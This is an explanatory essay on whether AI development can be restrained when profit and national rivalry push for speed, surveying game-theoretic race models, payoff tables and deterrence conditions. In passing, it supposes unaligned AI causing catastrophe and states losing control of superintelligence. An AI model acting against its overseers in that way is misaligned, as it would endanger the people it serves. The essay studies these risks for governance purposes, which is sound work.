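# Restraining transformative technologies when commercial and strategic incentives are strong

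## What restraint means and why strong incentives are thought to defeat it

An actor shows restraint when it has the ability and a reason to pursue a technology but decides not to develop it, to delay or limit it, to attach conditions to it, or not to use it. Governments, companies and scientists have restrained some weapons, medical techniques and energy sources, and have failed to restrain others. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current test case because companies expect very large profits from it and states expect military and economic power.

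Dario Amodei takes the pessimistic view in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of 26 January 2026. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation will find it very difficult to impose any restraint on it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* picked this out as the essay's bleakest passage. Amodei runs Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

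The recipe for powerful AI is simple, he wrote, little more than the right data and enough computation, so if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would carry on, because the economic and military value is enormous and nobody can enforce a halt. He concluded that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, but he thought a slight moderation was possible. Democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thought this might win democracies a lead of a few years at most, since autocracies would eventually make their own, and democracies could use that time to build more carefully. He complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even this.

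By September 2026 Amodei had moved to calling for a slower pace, but his January argument still summarizes what many people in the industry and in government believe. It drew criticism at once. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi agreed with much of Amodei's essay but objected that he had affirmed his commitment to racing and ruled out doing much about the dangers he described. (A race here is a competition in which being first or ahead is worth so much that each side is tempted to sacrifice caution for speed.) In the essay, Amodei faults people who think AI will inevitably seek power for treating an argument about high-level incentives as proof. But his own case against a slowdown is largely the same kind of argument, and it also needs to be checked against what companies and states actually do.

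### Forms of restraint

"Slowing down" covers several different decisions:

- Not developing a technology leaves the capability unbuilt.
- Delaying means building it later than the actor could.
- Capping allows work up to a fixed limit, for instance a ceiling on compute, the processing capacity (chiefly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI models.
- Conditioning allows work to continue only after the developer has met a stated requirement, such as passing a safety test.
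- Not deploying means building the thing and then keeping it from use or sale.

Building a technology but not deploying it usually gives the weakest protection, because its owner can still use it privately, a thief can copy it, and new management can release it. Denying chips to a rival is different because it mainly restrains someone else. In Amodei's proposal, the democracies would exercise restraint in how they used their lead.

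In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts used the broader category of slowing, which includes any general fall in the speed of progress, any shift of effort from riskier projects to safer ones, and any halt to a type of work until its safety is clear. Some slowing involves no restraint. If investors lose interest in AI and stop funding it, progress slows, but nobody has given up anything they wanted.

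Any of the five forms can be unilateral, where one actor holds back without assurance that its rivals will do the same, or coordinated, where several rivals accept the same limit by agreement or under a common rule.

### Profit, national advantage and the size of the prize

Profit and national advantage both push against restraint, but they call for different remedies. A legislature can bind every company in its country by the same rule, so no firm loses ground to a domestic competitor by complying, but states answer to no such authority. Amodei relied on this difference. He expected a common legal framework to manage the race among companies within democracies, and saw nothing comparable that could bind autocracies.

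In practice the two pressures are hard to separate. Amodei noted that data centres already account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the financial interests of large technology companies to the political interests of the government that might regulate them.

In the same essay he imagined AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the firms that build on their products earning about $3 trillion in revenue a year, at a valuation of about $30 trillion, which by his figures is roughly a year's output of the United States. He calculated the revenue by valuing all labour in the economy at $60 trillion a year and supposing that AI labour sells for 20% of the human cost and wins a quarter of the market (0.20 × 0.25 × $60 trillion = $3 trillion).

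Amodei's company gains if people believe these projections. Investors have nonetheless put money behind similar hopes. Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in about a year, and Amodei described the data-centre boom as spending in anticipation of growth that AI had not yet produced. A good part of the incentive therefore comes from expected gains, and would weaken if people expected less.

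### When holding back is rational

Rivals face a collective action problem when each does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. In Grace's simplest game, two players each choose whether to build or hold back. A player who builds loses one unit, but takes ten units from the other if the other holds back. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
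|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, +9 |
| **A builds** | +9, −10 | −1, −1 |

A does better to build whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets +9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −10 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both build and get −1, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

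If the payoff for building alone were −1 instead of +9 for both players, and the rest of the table stayed the same, A would still prefer to build if B builds. But if B holds back, A would now prefer to hold back too, because 0 is better than −1. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

Grace reaches that −1 by supposing a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything both players own. The lone builder spends one unit and then has an even chance of winning ten or losing ten. Joint building also gets worse, at −6, but this doesn't change either player's best move. Under her rules, if the probability of destruction is p, building alone yields 9 − 20p on average, joint building yields −1 − 10p, and a player who holds back against a builder loses 10 whatever p is. Below p = 0.45 the game is a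 prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.45 and 0.9 it is an assurance game, and above 0.9 neither player wants to build, whatever the other does. These thresholds are not estimates for AI, because Grace made up the stakes, and she points out that the loss from human extinction is not ten times a research budget.

The difference matters for policy because it determines what an agreement has to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody must change the payoffs through penalties, payments or enforceable law, so Amodei's remark about missing enforcement is very damaging to the case for restraint. In an assurance game, both sides already want to keep the bargain, and the main threat is doubt about whether the other side will. Shared evidence of the danger, direct talks and verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping to a limit, can then help a great deal. Grace infers that if the United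 States would restrain AI but for its fear of China, then China is in an excellent position to propose a mutual slowdown.

But players act on how dangerous they believe the technology to be. If an optimist who puts p at 0.1 faces a pessimist who puts it at 0.6, the optimist builds regardless. The pessimist knows this and builds too, because building yields −7 and holding back yields −10. One unconvinced rival is therefore enough to restart the race, and Grace accepts that it makes little sense to hold back in hope when an opponent is known to be mistaken and is racing anyway.

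Even then, racing is not always the best reply. Grace built a more elaborate model in which each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. When she set the chance that unaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) causes doom at only 7% and had the rival put everything into speed, the other side's best move was still to put everything into safety. Making the likely winner safer was worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. She does not claim much for the model, whose answer is sensitive to the numbers a user enters, but it undercuts the assumption that a side should race whenever its opponent does.

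### Why pessimists expect restraint to fail

A payoff table assumes that the players know roughly what they are choosing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that they find this out in time. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a society can easily change its course but does not understand its effects well enough to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, industries and infrastructure depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

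Strong incentives plausibly make both halves of the dilemma worse. Heavy investment shortens the early period, and by the later period it has created owners, workers and officials who stand to lose from restrictions. Amodei's own policy in January had this problem. He wanted limited rules at first and stronger ones if clearer evidence of danger appeared, but by then the resistance he described would presumably have grown. Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to correct, which favours conditions and caps that a government sets early and can loosen later.

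In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) took a much longer view. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasoned that neglecting a capability rarely prevents it for good, because general progress in instruments and understanding either opens an indirect route to it or makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom did not present the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people never developed a technology that was feasible and necessary for some capability.

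The conjecture gives only limited support to pessimism about restraint. It sets no date, so a delay of fifty years is consistent with it. Bostrom also wrote that obtaining a capability does not mean anybody will use it. Even in its strongest form, the conjecture only rules out never developing a technology in a world that continues to do science, which leaves other forms of restraint open.

Rivalry, which Bostrom's argument does not depend on, is central to the account that Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave to 80,000 Hours in an interview released on 14 February 2025. Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces groups to adopt new technologies, in reply to an old saying that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. Many groups can ignore a new technology until one adopts it and gains an advantage. The others must then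 adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Dafoe has called this military–economic adaptationism. It would explain how a technology can spread without making people better off. He gives the example of farming, which evidence suggests lowered the typical person's health and welfare for a long stretch of history.

Sociologists and historians of the constructivist school object that anyone who looks closely at an invention finds people choosing among rival designs and hitting many dead ends, and that talk of inevitability excuses those who choose badly. Dafoe grants that they have described the details well, but argues that such studies cannot explain patterns across centuries, and that reformers who overrate human freedom will waste their effort where the system most resists change. He also told the same interviewer that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character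 of a few people.

Dafoe's mechanism works only where adoption helps the adopter, so competition would not spread a technology that promptly ruined whoever built it. The hard case, which may include AI, is a technology that benefits its owner early and harms everyone later. Competition could keep spreading such a technology until it caused a disaster. The mechanism also takes as long as rivals need to feel the competitive pressure, so it does not by itself rule out a pause of a few years.

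### Grace's reply

In 2022, Grace disputed the assumption, then common among people worried about AI, that slowing a technology would be radical and futile. She observed that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies open to it. Some have no value to anyone, and she counted AI that would probably destroy its makers among these, since no deep economic force pulls people to build it. She conceded that decision-makers might misjudge the danger or care more about a scientific triumph now than about later harm. So she turned to technologies that she guessed were valuable but that caution or ethics had held back, including nuclear energy, human cloning and genetically modified food.

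She also argued that economic forces are weaker than people suppose, even where nobody is resisting them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious, well-resourced attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. Even an incentive that large does not guarantee quick pursuit. Grace suspects that people habitually treat any economic force, however small, as unlimited and any restraint short of permanent as worthless.

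She argues that coordination seldom requires a world treaty. People come to behave alike because they share an interest, fear stigma or copy those around them. Countries with quite different cultures have become similarly cautious about altering human genes, though they never explicitly agreed to.

Her argument works well against strict inevitability, since a few genuine cases would be enough to refute it, but it is much weaker evidence about the odds of restraining AI. She presented her list as guesses about economic value, and she did not measure what was lost through restraint or how much progress it prevented. Because she chose technologies that had been slowed, her list cannot show how often attempts to slow a technology fail. None of her examples obviously combined expected profits on the scale Amodei describes with a contest between great powers.

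### Three tests for a case of restraint

Whether a historical case counts against the pessimists depends on the answers to three questions.

Judging a case of restraint requires knowing whether the actor gave up something it valued when it made the decision, such as revenue, a lead or a military option. A state that renounces a weapon it considers useless has shown nothing about how it would treat a decisive one. Grace put nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on her list, but wondered whether some of them "just aren't useful".

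One measure of restraint is how long it lasts. A ban that collapses when the technology becomes cheap, or when a rival breaks it, fits the pessimists' account better than one that survives both. No fixed number of years marks success, because a delay's value depends on how people use it. Even a short one can be very valuable if they make the technology safer in that time, but it achieves little if they only wait.

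Restraint has held a technology back only if the technology would have advanced further without it. Slow progress alone is no evidence of this, since penicillin developed slowly between 1928 and 1939 though nobody was restraining it. A prohibition alone is not evidence either, because some prohibitions cover things that nobody could yet build. Conversely, a company that stops work on a technology may lose its customers and staff to competitors and barely delay the technology's arrival.

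## Models of a race in which caution costs speed

In Grace's simplest game, a player either builds or holds back. A company that has already decided to build must still choose how much care to take when each month of testing may let a rival finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled that choice, and most later modellers have built on its version or tried to correct it.

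### How far ahead a team must be to afford caution

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never run their AIs, so the risk of disaster depends directly only on the winner's precautions.

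A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can concede and expect s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. Or it can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − d, and expect almost s − d. Overtaking pays when

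s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore choose safety of up to d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more, without encouraging the follower to overtake. It has no reason to choose less, since it is already winning.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give safety of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. The follower expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it concedes and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by cutting safety further. At full enmity, the same lead gives safety of only 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues state the same rule for the top two teams in a field of any size.

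Enmity also determines whether both teams would gain from a safety agreement. At e = 0.5, both would prefer a binding agreement on complete safety. The leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the follower's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. At e = 1, the follower's expected payoff is zero with or without the agreement, so it has no reason to sign.

### More teams and more information

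To calculate the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners helps little. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give for µ = 1, where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
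|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams and extra enmity generally raise the risk here, but adding teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

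The modellers were surprised to find that the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team in that position can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the case. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public, the reverse of the order in the table's top row. Public knowledge increases the risk when the two most capable teams learn that they are close.

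This result seems to conflict with the usual advice that rivals should be open with each other. The teams in the model choose once and can't negotiate, so they can use information only to compete. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

### Letting luck into the race

The d/e rule depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that certainty with a probability. Two states compete, each with a net performance k (its capability minus its safety), and the first wins with probability

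exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2 in net performance, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches d/e, so the older model is a special case in which luck plays no part.

Luck makes the race safer because a state has little reason to cut corners if doing so barely improves its chances. As m approaches zero, both states take full precautions. Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In simulations with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer while m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. It leads states to compete less hard if they find they are far apart, but to cut corners if they find they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. Enmity does not make states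 more careful in any version of the model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests, like the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. This seems closer to AI development than a race in which only the winner's system runs, since rival developers train and release systems at the same time.

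The modellers illustrate the private-information case with long-range missiles. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that the Soviet Union was mass-producing them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that it would have hundreds by 1959. The United States thought it was behind and built quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The episode fits the model but is weak support for it, because the modellers chose it as an illustration. Much of the contest was also over numbers of a known weapon, which they distinguish from a race to a new technology.

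The practical warning from these models is that a government that wrongly believes a small lead will be decisive will take risks that the real contest doesn't reward. Unfounded hype about fast and certain progress adds to the danger by encouraging that belief.

### When racing harms the racers

A race can also benefit the people in it, and Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* when it stops doing so. In their model, teams need many rounds of work to reach a prize. Teams that ignore safety work v times as fast, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams in the simulated population copy whichever strategy earns more.

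Suppose two teams are racing for a prize B that is large and near, and a careful team needs W rounds to reach it. If both teams are careful, they share the prize and each earns B/(2W) per round. If both are careless, they finish v times as fast and each earns vB/(2W) per round, but they keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. The pair does better by being careful when p, the probability of losing the prize, exceeds 1 − 1/v.

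Teams have an incentive to be careless because a careless team takes the whole prize when it faces a careful one. Against an even mix of opponents, carelessness earns (1 − p)(vB/W + vB/2W), while care earns only B/2W. Care therefore spreads only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3v).

If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams are careful without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, they race even though all of them would do better to be careful, so a rule against cutting corners would help them. Below 33%, they do better by racing, and the same rule would hurt them. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include a team that cuts corners and wins.

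If the prize is remote, teams earn their income mainly from sales in each round, and speed hardly matters. Teams can then be more careful than is profitable. Suppose each round's market is worth 4, safety costs a team 1, and nobody detects corner-cutting. At risks between 25% and 50%, teams that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move can hold out against careless ones, although everyone would earn more by taking the risk. A safety rule would keep them earning less.

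Han and colleagues present these zones as a guide to when regulation does harm, but they measure "social welfare" as the average earnings of the teams. They also tested a version in which one team's accident hurts its competitors, and the thresholds for the near prize didn't move. In both versions, people outside the race neither lose anything from accidents nor gain anything from earlier products. A regulator who counted deaths among bystanders would not treat a 30% chance of disaster as a zone for innovation. The wide middle band is the more useful finding because it shows that racers can need protection from each other even when only their own earnings count.

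### The cost of safety and the price of compute

All of these models fix the price of safety in lost speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In simplified form,

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β
safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ,

where safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

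If a developer doubles both of its compute budgets, its safety is multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ. When α and β are both 0.5, this doubling lowers the odds of a safe outcome by 29% if θ is 2 and raises them by 19% if θ is 0.5. More expensive compute therefore makes a race between identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on chips would help if danger grows faster than the means of controlling it, and would do harm otherwise. Nobody has measured θ for the most capable systems.

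Jensen and colleagues also looked at helping one side, which bears on Amodei's plan to deny chips to autocracies. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be both fast and safe. A moderate subsidy can increase the risk. Even helping the developer that would suffer most from a disaster can backfire, because its rival neglects safety to keep up. The case for a lead therefore depends on the lead being large and on the leader having no other reason to hurry once it has no competition. Amodei expected a lead of a few years at most, and in his essay he puts a very high value on getting AI's benefits soon.

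Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model at many chosen settings, but did not prove them. Developers in the model also can't leave the race, so it doesn't cover a company that gives up when its costs rise.

### Putting a calendar on the race

In these models, each team chooses its level of safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) makes safety depend partly on time as well. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month, so a lab that reaches a dangerous level of capability later will usually know more about safety by then. Each lab decides what share of its compute to devote to capability research during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

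Three racing labs get through that period in 18 months. If they all follow a common rule on the share of compute that goes to research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures are not forecasts. He then tuned the rewards for speed until racing labs chose to put half their compute into research, as his scenario assumes. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no setting of those rewards leads the labs to choose that share.

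Labs hurry partly because each hopes to win the market and partly because each bears only a share of the danger it adds. Competition for the market accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. That share falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%. Making labs liable for harm would therefore leave much of the pressure to hurry in place.

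Gan also found that when one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found openness dangerous because, in their model, teams learn how strong a rival is without gaining its strength. Actual publication falls between these two cases, since it is late and incomplete and also reaches foreign competitors.

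### Conditions for cooperation

Three researchers then at OpenAI asked what would lead a company to keep to a careful standard. In Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a company weighs four outcomes by the probability q that its rival will be careful. Care is rational if

q × (both careful) + (1 − q) × (careful alone) > q × (careless alone) + (1 − q) × (both careless).

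Five changes make this easier to satisfy:

- **High trust:** q rises, for instance because companies can see more of each other's work.
- **Shared upside:** both gain more when both are careful, as when customers pay extra for safe products.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses less by being careful alone.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains less by cutting corners alone, which is what fines and liability achieve.
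- **Shared downside:** both lose more if both are careless.

Grace's assurance game shows how much trust restraint can require. With her payoffs (0 for holding back together, −10 for holding back alone, −1 for building), a player should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will too. If the loss from holding back alone is 2 instead of 10, the player needs to be only more than 50% sure. In her prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by building even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

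Askell and colleagues think single-round games make the outlook seem too bleak, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward care and punish carelessness. But they add that if AI progresses too fast for regulation and liability to keep up, development may be more like a single round, even if no company gains an overwhelming lead. They also admit that real companies can be careful to varying degrees, and may be unable to tell whether a rival has broken an agreement.

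### Does AI fit the picture of an arms race?

Critics of the phrase "AI arms race" have a point about the word "arms". In an ordinary arms build-up, as Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it, states accumulate known weapons, and the main dangers are war and wasted money. In a technology race, the work itself can cause a disaster. Each state has much more control over the safety of its own work than over whether war breaks out, so it can reduce the danger by slowing down, even if its rival's arsenal stays the same.

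*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and disputes that racing is the best response whatever a rival does. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task.) It argues that advocates of a race assume a prisoner's dilemma, but overrate the prize and forget that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. The last point is a good objection to payoff tables, which treat the rival's move as given. It has less force against the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams already respond to one another and still end up in danger.

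The assumption of a single winner is more doubtful. Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market late often do better than the pioneers, since they can copy the pioneers' research and avoid their mistakes. Where latecomers can prosper, enmity in the model's sense is low, and a company with a small lead can be very cautious. The AI race may also have no end, with companies continually trying to stay ahead. The argument that closely matched companies have reason to hurry would still hold in that case.

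A close race is not always more dangerous than one with a wide gap. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players who were behind in a laboratory race took more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, a laggard that is only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report from an earlier version of that work that a wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow one when enmity is high. The d/e rule alone therefore can't justify a policy of keeping one side well ahead.

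Safety doesn't always slow development or reduce sales. Buyers won't want a self-driving car that crashes, for example, so making it safer can help it sell. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet Askell and colleagues see no general collapse of safety there, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers make carelessness expensive. They doubt that these pressures are yet as strong in AI, where buyers can't easily judge a system and much of the harm may fall on other people. The case for the models' pessimism is strongest for harms of that kind and much weaker for faults that a customer would notice.

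Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows the correct probability of disaster, but nobody knows it for advanced AI. Errors about rivals also matter. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Jensen and colleagues modelled developers who disagree about how hard safety is. They found that helping the more worried developer can be better, but is reliably better only if the disagreement is large and only the winner can cause a disaster. Mistaken beliefs can make a race more or less dangerous than the formulas imply, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

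All the models described here also treat each company or country as a single decision-maker. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians in the same government can interpret the same uncertainty differently. Employees and investors may also disagree with managers about what risks to take. Because the models leave out such disputes, they can't predict whether a faction that favours caution would win.

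*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if the United States and China both placed enormous value on being first, they would have less time for safety research, more secrecy and less chance of working together, and officials might come to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control. How much each country values being first depends partly on what it believes, and people who call a race unavoidable can help to bring one about. Self-interested rivals might not always behave this way. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms that can adjust their speed at every moment both pause when neither is ahead and they are not too far beyond what is safe.

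## Models in which rivals gain by holding back

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse for a team than the victory of a bitter enemy. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and ask when pausing work on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) would be in a state's own interest.

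### How belief in danger changes the game

Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state gets 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, and 1 − W if its rival does so. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, where both states get the same payoff, to 1, where the second state gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1. The winner never loses control if it paused, but does so 15% of the time if it raced. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

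Racing improves a state's chance of coming first by an amount that depends on technological uncertainty, σ. Two equally capable states each win half the time if they make the same choice. If only one of them races and σ is 0.1, the one that races wins 82% of the time. The table gives a state's expected payoff in that case, calculated from the model's formulas with W = 1.

| Loss if control fails | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
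|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C = 1** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| **C = 5** | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| **C = 10** | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

C is how bad a state thinks losing control would be, as a multiple of how good safe supremacy would be. When C is below about 1.6, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they face an assurance game, in which a state will pause if its rival also pauses. Above about 8.9, a state will pause even if its rival races.

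Both thresholds fall if rushing achieves less. Doubling σ to 0.2 cuts the lone racer's chance of winning to 68% and lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting W to 0.7 while keeping σ at 0.1 lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

A gap in capability can remove the need for trust. A state that leads by 0.2, more than the 0.15 that a racer gains in speed, still beats a racing laggard 62% of the time if it pauses. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races until C reaches about 3.6, above which both pause. Equally matched states would still need to trust each other at C = 4.

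The result depends heavily on how the model defines pausing. In the formulas, if both states pause, one of them still ends up owning a safe superintelligence, so a joint pause removes all the danger and the states lose nothing by it. A moratorium that lasted decades, or ended with the safety problem unsolved, would be worth less. If a joint pause were worth nothing to either state, the lower threshold would be about 5.7 instead of 1.6.

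States also act on C as they perceive it. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived C is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed later that year, and the safety institutes that governments have since founded. These are signs of concern, but none shows how a government weighs a disaster against defeat by a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a W close to 1.

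### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

On those assumptions, a state that wants to win has to avoid war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy. A rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that can overwhelm a superpower's forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup far easier.

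Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their illustration each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If q is the chance that the rival refrains, refraining is the better choice when

10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q),

so a state needs to be only about 11% confident in its rival. With Grace's payoffs it had to be 90% confident. Katzke and Futerman infer that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

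Their numbers understate how badly the state left behind would fare. It gets 0, just one point less than in a joint race, even though they assume its enemy would then have a decisive advantage. If being left behind were worth −10, the required confidence would rise to 58%. Assuming a decisive advantage makes a joint race look worse, which helps their case, but it also makes misplaced trust more dangerous.

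In their own example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state concerned only with its survival would build. For such a state to hold back, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could control AI in general by treaty, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, which they expect to need a distinct project that the ordinary economy doesn't yet rely on. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that commercial coding agents now have a crucial part in AI engineering. That makes the separation look doubtful, because ordinary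 products may speed up the research that a treaty would have to limit.

### Catching a cheat in time

Even if each round is a prisoner's dilemma, rivals who meet repeatedly may hold back because they fear losing future cooperation. Suppose a state gets R per period when both hold back, P when both race, and T when it secretly races alone, with T > R > P. The discount factor δ is the weight the state puts on the next period relative to the present one. It is lower if the state is impatient or expects the contest to end soon.

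Both states hold back until one discovers that the other has cheated, and from then on both race for good. If discovery takes k periods, the two options are worth

holding back: R/(1 − δ)
cheating: [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The discount factor must be at least 0.50 if discovery takes one period, about 0.84 if it takes four and about 0.94 if it takes twelve. A state with a discount factor of 0.75 would comply if cheating were discovered within two periods, but would cheat if discovery took three.

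The threat of retaliation works only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose that with probability w the cheat gains an unassailable lead before anyone notices, and collects 5 forever. Its average payoff per period after discovery is then V = 5w + (1 − w), and V replaces P in the condition. If w is 25%, V is 2, and a cheat that takes four periods to catch is deterred only if its discount factor is at least 0.90. If w is 50%, V is 3 and the right-hand side reaches 1, so the condition fails for every discount factor below 1. A patient state is then no safer as a partner, because it also places more value on a permanent lead.

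But if rushing to win might end in disaster, the prize is worth less than 5. When the danger is great enough to bring V back below R, a sufficiently patient state will hold back even if cheating would certainly win. The argument for repeated cooperation between AI powers therefore depends on believing either that no lead would be decisive or that a lead won by rushing would be too dangerous to want.

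### Firms that slow down together

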